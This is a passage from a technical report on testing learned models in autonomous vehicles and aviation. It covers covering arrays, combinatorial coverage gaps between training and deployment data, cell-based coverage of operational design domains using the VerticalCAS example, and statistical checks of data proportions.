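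A better reply is that one fix may cover many related surprises. If each of the thousand fixes in the second case removed 50 kinds of surprise instead of one, half of the 100,000 would disappear and the distance between surprises would double to two million miles. Koopman accepts in a summary of his argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. How much it helps depends on how closely the surprises resemble one another, which nobody seems to have measured. Fixes can also fail. Koopman's 2026 essay cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

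Developers could instead aim to detect each surprise before it causes harm. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a possible safety argument in which a company monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) also considers monitoring in the field essential. It warns that if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of ISO 21448's unknown hazardous scenarios before deployment might cost more than any company can afford. Vehicles would then first encounter the remaining scenarios during normal operation, so the approach is acceptable only if most of those encounters end in near misses.

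Companies already rely on remote assistants to handle some of these encounters. Koopman now thinks that robotaxis could not operate generally without such help. For it to work, he says, the car must realise that it needs help, although learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. The assistant must then understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and have enough time and control to act. The assistant will also sometimes make mistakes that the car cannot correct.

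Monitoring and remote assistance work best when unexpected events happen one at a time. Koopman and colleagues warn that edge cases can be correlated, as they were in the San Francisco blackout.

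## Combinations of conditions and how many of them to test

Developers can combine the values in an ODD themselves and produce the resulting conditions in a simulator or on a test flight, rather than wait for rare combinations to occur in operation. The number of combinations makes this difficult. An ODD with 12 parameters and four ranges for each has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, full combinations. Running them all at one simulated test per second would take more than six months, and a thirteenth parameter would extend this to more than two years.

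Combination testing has a more modest goal. Testers choose a small number t and make sure that every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. With k parameters and v ranges for each, the number of these combinations is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of k. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 1,056.

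The number of tests can be much smaller than that, because each test sets all 12 parameters and so covers 66 pairs at once. At least vᵗ tests are needed, because any set of t parameters has vᵗ combinations of values and each test covers only one of them.

| Values combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,056 | 16 |
| 3 | 14,080 | 64 |
| 4 | 126,720 | 256 |
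| 6 | 3,784,704 | 4,096 |
| 12 (full combinations) | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |

Testers can rarely cover every combination with this minimum number of tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that they may need two or three times as many. Even so, about 20,000 tests could cover all 48 million four-way combinations of 20 inputs with ten values each.

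### A covering array for the runway camera

Testers call a set of tests that contains every t-way combination at least once a covering array. To keep the example small, take four of the camera's parameters with three ranges each. They have 81 full combinations, but nine tests cover every pair. The designers can build the array one column at a time:

1. Write down the nine combinations of sun angle and runway surface, one per row.
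2. Add visibility, so that each of its ranges appears once with every sun angle and once with every surface.
3. Add the approach angle in the same way, so that each of its ranges also appears once with every range of visibility.

| Test | Sun angle | Surface | Visibility | Approach angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10° | dry | over 8 km | shallow |
| 2 | below 10° | damp | 5–8 km | medium |
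| 3 | below 10° | wet | 3–5 km | steep |
| 4 | 10–30° | dry | 5–8 km | steep |
| 5 | 10–30° | damp | 3–5 km | shallow |
| 6 | 10–30° | wet | over 8 km | medium |
| 7 | over 30° | dry | 3–5 km | medium |
| 8 | over 30° | damp | over 8 km | steep |
| 9 | over 30° | wet | 5–8 km | shallow |

The four parameters form six pairs with nine combinations each, 54 in total. Each test covers six combinations, one from each pair, so nine tests cover all 54 without repeats. This is unusual, because arrays in which every combination appears equally often do not exist for every set of parameters, according to a tutorial by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019). Covering arrays always exist, because they allow repeats.

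The tutorial's standard example has ten on/off settings, which give 1,024 full combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three settings, and each choice has eight combinations of values, so a three-way array has to cover 960 three-setting combinations. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array that does this in 13 tests.

The camera's array includes a low sun over a wet runway only in test 3, where visibility is 3 to 5 km. If the glare blinds the camera only in clear air, the failure requires three particular values at once, and none of the nine tests combines all three. The nine tests would still satisfy EASA's objective LM-16 for these four parameters. A three-way array would include the dangerous combination, but it would need at least 27 tests.

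Some combinations cannot occur, and testers have to leave them out. If the array included the camera's rain parameter, for example, no test could combine 5 mm of rain per hour with a dry runway for long. Testers therefore need the ODD's relations between parameters as well as its list of them. If the ODD wrongly excludes a combination, however, tests drawn from the array will miss it.

With a fixed number of tests, there is also a tradeoff between covering combinations of more parameters and dividing each parameter into finer ranges. If each parameter has v ranges, covering every combination of t parameters takes at least vᵗ tests. 10,000 tests therefore allow at most 100 ranges per parameter for pairs, ten for four-way combinations and four for six-way combinations. With only four ranges for the sun angle, the lowest might run from 0 to 15 degrees, which is again too wide to guarantee a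 test in the glare.

### Evidence for stopping at six

Testers have a reason to believe that small combinations are enough, at least for conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues collected failure reports and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the number is two. Their paper covers these systems:

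| System | Evidence | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls over 15 years | Two or fewer in 97% of cases, at most four |
| Mozilla web browser and Apache web server | Bug databases of early versions | One or two in more than 70% of cases, at most six |
| NASA system for scientific data | 329 error reports from development and testing | At most six |
| Administrative database | Two known faults in one small part | At most two |
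| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe | Tests of all pairs | Pairs revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug, about half of others |

Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* adds network security software and a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, though researchers had planted the errors in that module. The maximum number of conditions that had to combine to cause a failure was still between four and six.

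A likely explanation is that programmers write rules with few conditions. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". Any test that meets both conditions will reach the faulty code, whatever the other inputs are.

The evidence has gaps. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices in the medical study, only 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions. Failures with five or six conditions are presumably harder to reconstruct, so the other 233 may include more of them. In LogiGear Magazine's *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn cautions that failures with more than six parameters may exist, though he has not seen one. According to the 2004 paper, the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and it assumes each parameter has a small set of distinct values.

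Some major failures involved a single condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and the software could not convert the larger number. Testing all six-way combinations would have missed this if the tested velocities stopped at Ariane 4's limit. This is another wrong-range fault, which testing larger combinations does not help to find.

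### Failures of learned models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for learned models, and there are good reasons to doubt that the same limit applies. A one-megapixel image gives a network a million brightness values, and no programmer has written a rule that makes the output depend on only six of them. Testing every pair of pixels would be impossible, and also pointless because most combinations of pixel values look like random noise.

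Testers can combine named conditions such as rain and sun angle instead. But two images can match on all 12 parameters and still differ in a shadow or a patch of rubber on the markings, so the network may succeed on one and fail on the other. One test per combination is therefore not enough. If the camera fails on 10% of images with a low sun and a wet runway, a single test has a 90% chance of passing. Testers would need 29 images with that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

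Learned models may also fail when several mild problems add up. Suppose the network detects the runway with a confidence of 0.95 in perfect conditions, needs at least 0.5 to report it, and loses 0.1 for each of blur, haze, low contrast, vibration, rain on the lens and a low sun. Any four of these reduce the confidence to 0.55, but any five reduce it to 0.45, and the network misses the runway. A pairwise array guarantees only that each pair of these conditions appears together in at least one test. It may include a test with five of them, but only by chance.

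*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combination testing assumes most failures come from combinations of a few conditions. The paper adds that earlier uses of the method in deep learning aimed for coverage and variety but did not predict how a model would behave when many disturbances occur together.

What a covering array guarantees depends on how testers define the parameters, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. Suppose testers alter each image in one of five ways at one of three levels of strength, and do the same to each question. If they treat "kind and level" as one parameter with 15 values for the image and another for the question, covering all pairs takes 15 × 15 = 225 tests. If they treat kind and level as separate parameters, 25 tests can cover all pairs. Both sets of tests achieve 100% pairwise coverage, but the smaller one omits most combinations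 of a specific image alteration with a specific question alteration.

Some researchers test combinations of activity among a network's artificial neurons. DeepCT, described in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), generates inputs until they have produced the desired combinations. This can take a lot of computation in large models, and high neuron coverage does not necessarily reveal more failures. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence of this and therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

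### Combinations missing from the training data

The same counting method can compare two data sets, such as the images from training and those from deployment. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed this measure for machine learning. Write Dₜ for the set of t-way combinations that appear in a data set D, and Uₜ for all those that are possible. Then

coverage of D = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. For training data S and deployment data T,

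gap = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator is the number of combinations that occur in deployment but not in training. A gap of 0 means the training data contain every combination that occurs in deployment, and a gap of 1 means they contain none of them.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives a small example with four two-valued parameters. There are 24 possible pairs of values, and the tests contain 19 of them, so coverage is 79%. The overall figure doesn't show that for one pair of parameters, the tests contain only two of the four combinations. The paper also describes a hypothetical vehicle whose simulations include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Snow and sunshine each appear in the simulations, so only a count of pairs would reveal the omission.

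Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on small satellite images from California. A network had to decide whether each image showed a plane (details in Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021, *ATTL*). The data set recorded little beyond the location, so the researchers calculated 12 properties of each image, such as average redness, and divided each property's values into three ranges. They then counted combinations of one property's range with the right answer, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

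The 21,151 images from Southern California contained 60 of these combinations (83%), and the 10,849 from Northern California contained 67 (93%). Eight of the northern combinations did not occur in the south, a gap of 12%. Only one of the 60 southern combinations did not occur in the north, a gap of 2%. A network trained on southern images was 98% accurate on southern images and 92.19% accurate on northern ones. A network trained on northern images showed no such drop when tested on southern ones.

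The gap therefore predicted which direction would be harder, and the larger data set was the less complete one. But one comparison between two regions is weak evidence for a general rule, because a random guess would have been right half the time.

Ahamed and colleagues also used the gap to choose new training images. They added 395 northern images with four-way combinations that the southern data lacked, and accuracy rose to 96.47%, compared with 94.90% after adding 395 random northern images. With three-way combinations and 150 images, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because the researchers removed the added images from the test set. Targeted selection therefore took out the unfamiliar images and probably left an easier test than random selection did.

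Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, provide a more detailed experiment. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits that they had rotated. They described each image by four parameters: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map produced by an autoencoder (a network that compresses images into a few numbers). They then compared pairs of values in the upright and rotated images:

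| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that upright ones lack | Pairs in the upright images that rotated ones lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Cody and colleagues emphasise the last column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls, and present it as a rebuttal to critics who had found no link between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But the third column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether deployment will bring anything new. It stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, so a small gap of this kind does not guarantee that a model will work.

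The measure did better at picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 18% of those with at least one new pair. But 8,317 of the 10,000 images were in the first group, so about three quarters of all errors occurred on images that the training data supposedly covered.

In early experiments, Cody and colleagues found no correlation when they left out the region on the autoencoder's map. The other three parameters barely change when a digit is rotated, so measuring them could not reveal what was going wrong. The runway camera has the same problem if nobody records the sun's direction.

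Which parameters to record is therefore an empirical question. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the 2022 paper, report tests on RarePlanes, another set of aerial images of planes. They left out some values during training and checked whether performance dropped. The effect was statistically clear for landscape type and hour of day, but not for camera angle. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) likewise notes that how useful coverage measures are depends heavily on the data set. Developers can reasonably use a coverage gap to decide what data to collect next, but they should not use it to predict accuracy unless they have checked that it does so for their own model and parameters.

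### From an ODD to test scenarios

According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the CACTus framework of Diemert and colleagues models an ODD's input space systematically and uses combination testing and expert judgement to derive a manageable set of scenarios. Expert judgement is important because a row of an array, such as test 3 for the runway camera, specifies only conditions, and somebody still has to choose the events that turn them into a scenario.

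Expert judgement can also reintroduce the omissions that a systematic method should prevent. An expert who thinks wet runways and low sun never coincide might remove the pair to save a test. Removing only physically impossible combinations, and recording the reason for each removal, would be safer.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that CACTus does not measure how well its scenarios represent the frequencies in the ODD. A covering array ignores those frequencies by design. If the camera failed only test 3 of its nine tests, its failure rate in the array would be 11%. But in the earlier example, a low sun and a wet runway coincide on only one approach in 1,000, so even a camera that always failed on that pair would fail on 0.1% of approaches because of it. To estimate reliability, testers have to weight each result by how often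 its conditions occur.

### Counting only works with accurate labels

Testers know the conditions in a simulated test because they chose them, but recorded data often come without this information. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) explains that every sample needs descriptive attributes that correspond to the operating parameters. For the camera, somebody has to look at each image to see whether the runway is wet.

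According to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short driving scene for 68 kinds of conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. At that rate, labeling the paper's 90,000 scenes by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. The team worked with Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, to automate the task.

The researchers first trained a large vision-language model, which processes images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes. This model then labelled 80,000 more, and SCOUT, a much smaller model, learned to reproduce its labels from data the car's software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model, so SCOUT could label all 90,000 scenes in about 180 hours.

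On 2,000 test scenes, about 82% of the conflicts SCOUT reported were real (a precision of 0.82), and it found about 79% of the real conflicts (a recall of 0.79). Both figures are averages over the kinds of conflict. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model.

These accuracy figures are less certain than they look. Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels as human-made, but a mostly automated program produced them, so the scores partly measure agreement between programs. The large model also matched every label in 76.2% of scenes but only 84.5% of individual labels overall, which is hard to reconcile. If both figures cover all 68 kinds of conflict, it must have got about 65% of the labels wrong in the remaining scenes.

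Precision of 0.82 may be good enough to estimate how common a conflict is, but it causes problems when counting combinations. If errors in two labels are independent, both are correct in only about 67% (0.82 × 0.82) of the scenes where SCOUT assigns them together. The problem is worst for rare combinations. In the earlier example, 7,000 of the camera's 70,000 test images show a low sun, and only one of those also shows a wet runway. A labelling program that mistakes 1% of dry or damp runways for wet ones would add about 70 false examples to the one real one.

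Missed labels are less harmful than false ones, because they make a combination look emptier than it is and at worst lead developers to collect more images of a kind they already have. A single falsely labeled image can make an empty combination look covered. Developers can guard against this by having people check the images in the combinations that have the fewest. For the camera's low sun and wet runway, that means checking 71 images instead of 70,000.

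## Dividing the whole domain into cells and counting the empty ones

Combination testing deliberately leaves most full combinations of conditions untested. In a stricter check, developers treat each full combination of ranges as a cell and require at least one test or data point in every cell that matters. The example with 12 parameters already had 16.8 million cells, so developers need a defensible way to discard most of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), 2026) proposes a way to do this for aviation, where EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD.

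### From an ODD to a list of empty cells

To try the method on the runway camera, suppose its designers end up with 15 ranges for the time of day, 12 for the sun angle, five for rain (none and four levels of intensity), three for the runway surface, and four each for visibility and the approach angle. That makes 15 × 12 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 43,200 cells. They then go through five steps:

1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions. If the time of day affects the camera only through the sun angle, the designers can drop it, which leaves 2,880 cells.
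2. Analyse the dependencies between the remaining parameters. Some follow from physical laws, while others have to be estimated from data.
3. Remove cells that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. Rain never falls on a dry runway for long, so four of the 15 combinations of rain and surface disappear, and 2,112 cells remain.
4. Set the size of the ranges, with finer ones where a parameter has more influence on safety.
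5. Count the cells that contain data, list the empty ones, run new tests for them and count again.

Write B for the set of cells that remain after step 3. The coverage ratio is

r = (cells in B with at least one data point) / (all cells in B)

and the developers are finished only when r = 1.

Grouping parameters can hide a dangerous condition. If the designers merged rain and runway surface into a single "wetness" parameter, they could no longer distinguish a runway that is wet during rain from one that is wet just after it, and the glare occurs only after the rain. Stefani and colleagues therefore want developers to check each group, for instance by temporarily splitting it to see whether new unsafe behaviour appears.

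Dependencies estimated from data do not reduce the number of cells. Developers can use them to work out how likely each cell is, but if every cell must be tested, even one that occurs once in a million approaches needs a test. Stefani and colleagues allow developers to filter out very unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees. For the camera, this filtering would be a mistake. A low sun over a wet runway without rain takes up 32 of the 2,112 cells (2 × 4 × 4). Together these cells contain at most one approach in 1,000, so on average each contains at most one in 32,000. A filter that removed cells rarer than one in 10,000 would probably delete most of them.

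### A system that tells pilots to climb or descend

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system based on neural networks. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, it advises the pilot to climb or descend. They used its five inputs as the ODD:

| Input | Values | Ranges at first | Ranges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's height relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
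| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Most of the reduction came from collapsing two inputs into a single range each, because the intruder flew level in all the simulations and the researchers considered the previous advice irrelevant to the geometry of an encounter.

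They then removed encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. A near mid-air collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically. If the intruder flies level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that can still lead to a near collision is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

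With ten seconds left, the bound is 633 feet, so the researchers dropped all cells with a larger gap. With about 26 seconds or more left, the bound covers the whole height range and removes no cells.

A further rule removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the intruder is above and the pilot's own aircraft is descending. Together, the two rules left 76,416 of the 192,000 cells, a reduction of 60.2%. The paper gives only this combined figure, but the separate effects can be calculated. The aircraft are moving apart in exactly half of the cells, and the height bound removes 19,584 of the remaining 96,000.

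The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, one for each recorded moment. They fell in 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that the rules had kept (2.62%). The rules had therefore removed more than two thirds of the cells with data. This is probably because the simulated aircraft followed the system's advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so many rows show the two aircraft already moving apart.

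Nobody had designed the simulations to achieve coverage, so the low figure is no criticism of VerticalCAS. But it shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage, and the researchers now have a list of 74,415 empty cells to turn into new scenarios.

### Dangerous encounters among the removed cells

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction is conservative and that "no safety-relevant combination is discarded". The height bound supports this claim as long as the intruder flies level. But the ODD allows intruders to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and the paper notes that the bound must then use the sum of both aircraft's vertical speeds. With ten seconds left, the largest dangerous gap rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. The rule therefore removes encounters that could end in a collision, such as one in which an intruder 900 feet above a climbing aircraft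 descends fast.

The researchers could have avoided this problem by limiting the ODD to level intruders, but a pilot cannot choose which aircraft to meet. If they had kept the intruder's 32 ranges of vertical speed, the total before applying the two rules would have been 6,144,000 cells, and the same data would have covered about 0.1% of them.

The system uses its previous advice to avoid alternating between "climb" and "descend". Stefani and colleagues leave this input out because they want to test whether the advice fits the geometry. But a network that uses it can give different advice for the same geometry. If the last advice was to climb, for example, the network might wrongly reverse it, and the pilot would lose several seconds undoing the first manoeuvre. A test of the same encounter with no previous advice would not reveal this error.

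The rule about aircraft moving apart is the weakest of the reductions. Suppose the intruder is 50 feet above, the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 180 feet per minute (3 feet per second), and the closest approach is ten seconds away. The gap grows to only 80 feet. If the aircraft also pass close together horizontally, this is a near mid-air collision by the paper's threshold, without either pilot changing anything. About 470 of the removed cells are like this, judging each cell by its midpoint. The paper does not mention an exception for them, and the total of 76,416 comes out exactly only if there was none.

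Vertical speeds can also change. The height bound allows for this by assuming that the aircraft might move at the worst permitted speed for all the remaining time, whatever its current speed. But the rule about moving apart assumes that the aircraft keeps its present direction. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above, the pilot's own aircraft is descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb. Climbing at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) would cut the gap to 100 feet in eight seconds. Removing the cell assumes that the network will not make this error, which a tester would want to find.

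Without this rule, the height bound alone would leave 152,832 cells. Physics therefore justifies a reduction of about 20% for a level intruder, not 60%.

For such a small system, developers may not need a reduction. A computer could probably run a network with five inputs on all 55 million cells within minutes, although following each encounter in a flight simulator would take much longer. The researchers call the example a proof of concept and kept it small so that the steps are easy to follow. Developers will need the method mainly for ODDs with many more parameters, where a wrong constraint would be much harder to spot.

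Even a perfect set of constraints would only remove cells from the domain the designers defined. In a companion paper on the same kind of system, the DLR researchers let the relative height range up to 2,800 feet instead of 1,500. An intruder at a relative height of 2,000 feet has no cell in the smaller domain, so counting that domain's cells would never show that the case was missing.

### What one data point in a cell shows

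A cell counts as covered once a single data point falls into it. Stefani and colleagues say this shows that someone has tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there. They refer to a model from software testing in which a test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

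How much we can learn from testing one point also depends on what varies inside the cell. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of height, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. The intruder always flies level, so two points in the same cell are nearly identical to the network if the previous advice was the same. If the previous advice was different, the network may respond differently, and success on one point is weak evidence of success on the other. Images from the runway camera can also vary widely within a cell, so success on one image is weak evidence of success on the rest.

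### Whether the data match the expected frequencies

A data set can cover every cell and still have the wrong proportions. The companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, checks the proportions one parameter at a time. Developers choose a target distribution for each parameter and compare the data with it. The target preferably comes from real operation, otherwise from simulations, a plausible statistical assumption or expert judgement.

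EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others, for this comparison. Its statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The researchers rejected the test because it becomes too strict with large data sets. Suppose two ranges should each contain half the data but actually contain 50.1% and 49.9%. With 10,000 rows, χ² is 0.04, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With ten million rows, χ² is 40 and the data fail, although the proportions are the same. The test also assumes independent observations, but many rows come from consecutive moments of the same simulated flight, a problem the paper does not discuss.

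The paper uses two other measures. Cramér's V removes the effect of the number of rows n:

V = √(χ² / n)

In the example, V is 0.002 for both data sets. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares each range's target share P with its share Q of the data:

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as the data fall short in ranges where the target is large. An empty range would make D infinite, so the researchers set Q to 0.000001 there. They rate D below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding limits for V are 0.10 and 0.40. The researchers suggested these limits themselves, since EASA sets none.

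| Parameter | Ranges with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical system: relative height | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical system: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Vertical system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: distance | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
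| Horizontal system: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal system: intruder's speed | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Relative height shows why the proportions matter. The data include points in about 90% of its ranges, but most points lie within 500 feet of the intruder's height, while the target distribution is much more spread out. The target may be wrong here, because the researchers based it on expert judgement and acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small height differences.

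The published values of V do not seem to fit the printed formula. For the vertical system's time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 and at most 1.97 million rows give a χ² of no more than 3.3. With 100 ranges, the test rejects only when χ² exceeds about 123, yet the paper reports a firm rejection for this parameter. The researchers may also have divided χ² by the degrees of freedom (99 here), a step they mention in their discussion, which would make the published V about a tenth of what the formula gives. The correct value for the relative height would then be about 1.7, a clear fail, and the two measures would no longer disagree about it.

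### A good score with rare events missing

Suppose that one range should contain 0.01% of the data and contains none, while everything else matches the target. Its contribution to the divergence is

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.0005

That is about a hundredth of what the "excellent" rating permits, so the data could lack a hundred such ranges, which together make up one approach in 100, and still receive that rating. Cramér's V is hardly more sensitive, since one such missing range gives a V of 0.01. By contrast, an empty range that should hold 1% of the data adds about 0.09 and rules out the top rating by itself.

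The companion paper guards against part of this problem by accepting a parameter only if each of its ranges contains at least one data point, and only then considering the divergence. Developers can therefore miss a gap in a single parameter only if they rely on the divergence score alone. The check does not cover combinations of parameters, which the researchers leave to the cell-counting method.

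The two checks can then work against each other. Suppose the camera's designers have 70,000 images in realistic proportions, and that 100 rare combinations each occur on one approach in 10,000. The data contain about seven images of each, but the designers want 300, enough to support a failure rate below 1% if the camera passes on all of them. They have to add 29,300 images. The rare combinations now make up 30% of the data instead of 1%, and even a comparison of just two groups, rare and ordinary, gives

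D = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.30) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.70) ≈ 0.31

which counts as poor. The DLR researchers propose to check the proportions first and the combinations afterwards, returning to the start whenever they add data. With these numbers, every attempt to fill the rare cells would spoil the proportions again.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, contains a real example of this conflict. It compares recordings of radio speech between pilots and air traffic controllers with the make-up of the workforce. Women made 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference figure of 20%, so the data failed. To reach 20%, a developer would have to discard 12,318 of the 16,532 recordings of female controllers. The speech recogniser would then have less material on the voices that are rarer at work, where it is most likely to need more.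 Women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference of 5%, but 25.3% of all the recordings, far above the reference of 4.9%, so a single comparison for everyone would have hidden the match in the pilots' data.

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues accept that the trade-off is necessary, because a model will not learn rare cases properly unless developers increase their share of the training data. For test data, developers can avoid most of the conflict by weighting each cell's failure rate by how often the cell occurs. They can then test rare cells as heavily as they like and still estimate the overall failure rate. This needs reliable frequencies and accurate labels, but it avoids discarding useful data. In training data, the extra rare examples change what the model learns, so developers have to check that performance on ordinary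 cases has not suffered.

### Measuring coverage without cells

Some researchers measure coverage geometrically because cells have sharp edges and their number grows quickly. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) compared several such measures, and both DLR papers discuss their work.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data points. It gives a clear boundary but ignores how the points are spread inside it. The runway camera's six parameters form a box with 64 corners (2⁶), so 64 images, one at each corner, would give a hull that fills the box. Every ordinary landing approach would then count as covered, although the data contained none. Hulls are also hard to compute when there are many parameters. They may still help to predict where a model has to extrapolate. EASA's report cites a study of 109 data sets in which the hull of the training data proved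 relevant to how well models generalise.

Another measure draws a sphere around each data point and adds up the space the spheres cover. The result depends heavily on the chosen radius. Take ten images with evenly spaced sun angles between 0 and 60 degrees. If each image covers 1 degree to either side, together they cover 20 degrees, or 33% of the range. If each covers 5 degrees, the total is 100 degrees, or 167%, unless the overlaps are subtracted. Hirschle and colleagues also found that the measure can exceed 100%.

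They preferred kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump K on every data point xᵢ and averages the n bumps:

density at x = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Where the density is low, data are scarce. According to Stefani and colleagues, estimating density handles many parameters better and helps find thinly covered regions. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and decide what density is too low. If the bumps are wide, thousands of images of a low sun over a damp runway will raise the estimate for the neighbouring case of a low sun over a wet runway, and the missing images of glare will look less like a gap.

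According to Stefani and colleagues, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) also divide the ODD, but into larger pieces called "micro-ODDs". They argue that each micro-ODD is complete, then combine these arguments into one for the whole ODD. Within each micro-ODD, they represent objects as generic volumes instead of listing every kind of object. A box of a certain size in the lane could stand for a fallen mattress, a crate or something nobody has thought of.

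That is an advantage over a list, at least for the part of a car that plans its path, which has to avoid the box whatever is inside. It helps less with a camera's network, which might detect a crate but miss a mattress of the same size. Splitting the ODD also creates borders between the pieces, and some dangerous conditions arise when a vehicle crosses one, such as when an aircraft comes out of a shower into low sun. A convincing argument for the whole ODD would need to include these transitions.

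### Two EASA research projects on data completeness

EASA had already sponsored two attempts to turn its demands into working methods. One of them, ForMuLA, which it carried out with the aerospace company Collins and published in April 2023, examined formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* emphasizes neural networks, and the project's example was a network that estimates a part's remaining useful life. Cofer (2023) lists robustness and stability among the properties the project verified, but notes that it checked data quality with statistical methods. This is understandable, because a proof that data are complete needs a precise definition of "complete".

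ForMuLA's completeness check resembles cell counting, in that developers divide the ODD into subspaces and confirm that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by looking at a chart, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be. The project also recommended Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a fixed number of samples so that each range of each parameter appears once. With two parameters and ten ranges each, ten samples reach every range but only ten of the 100 cells.

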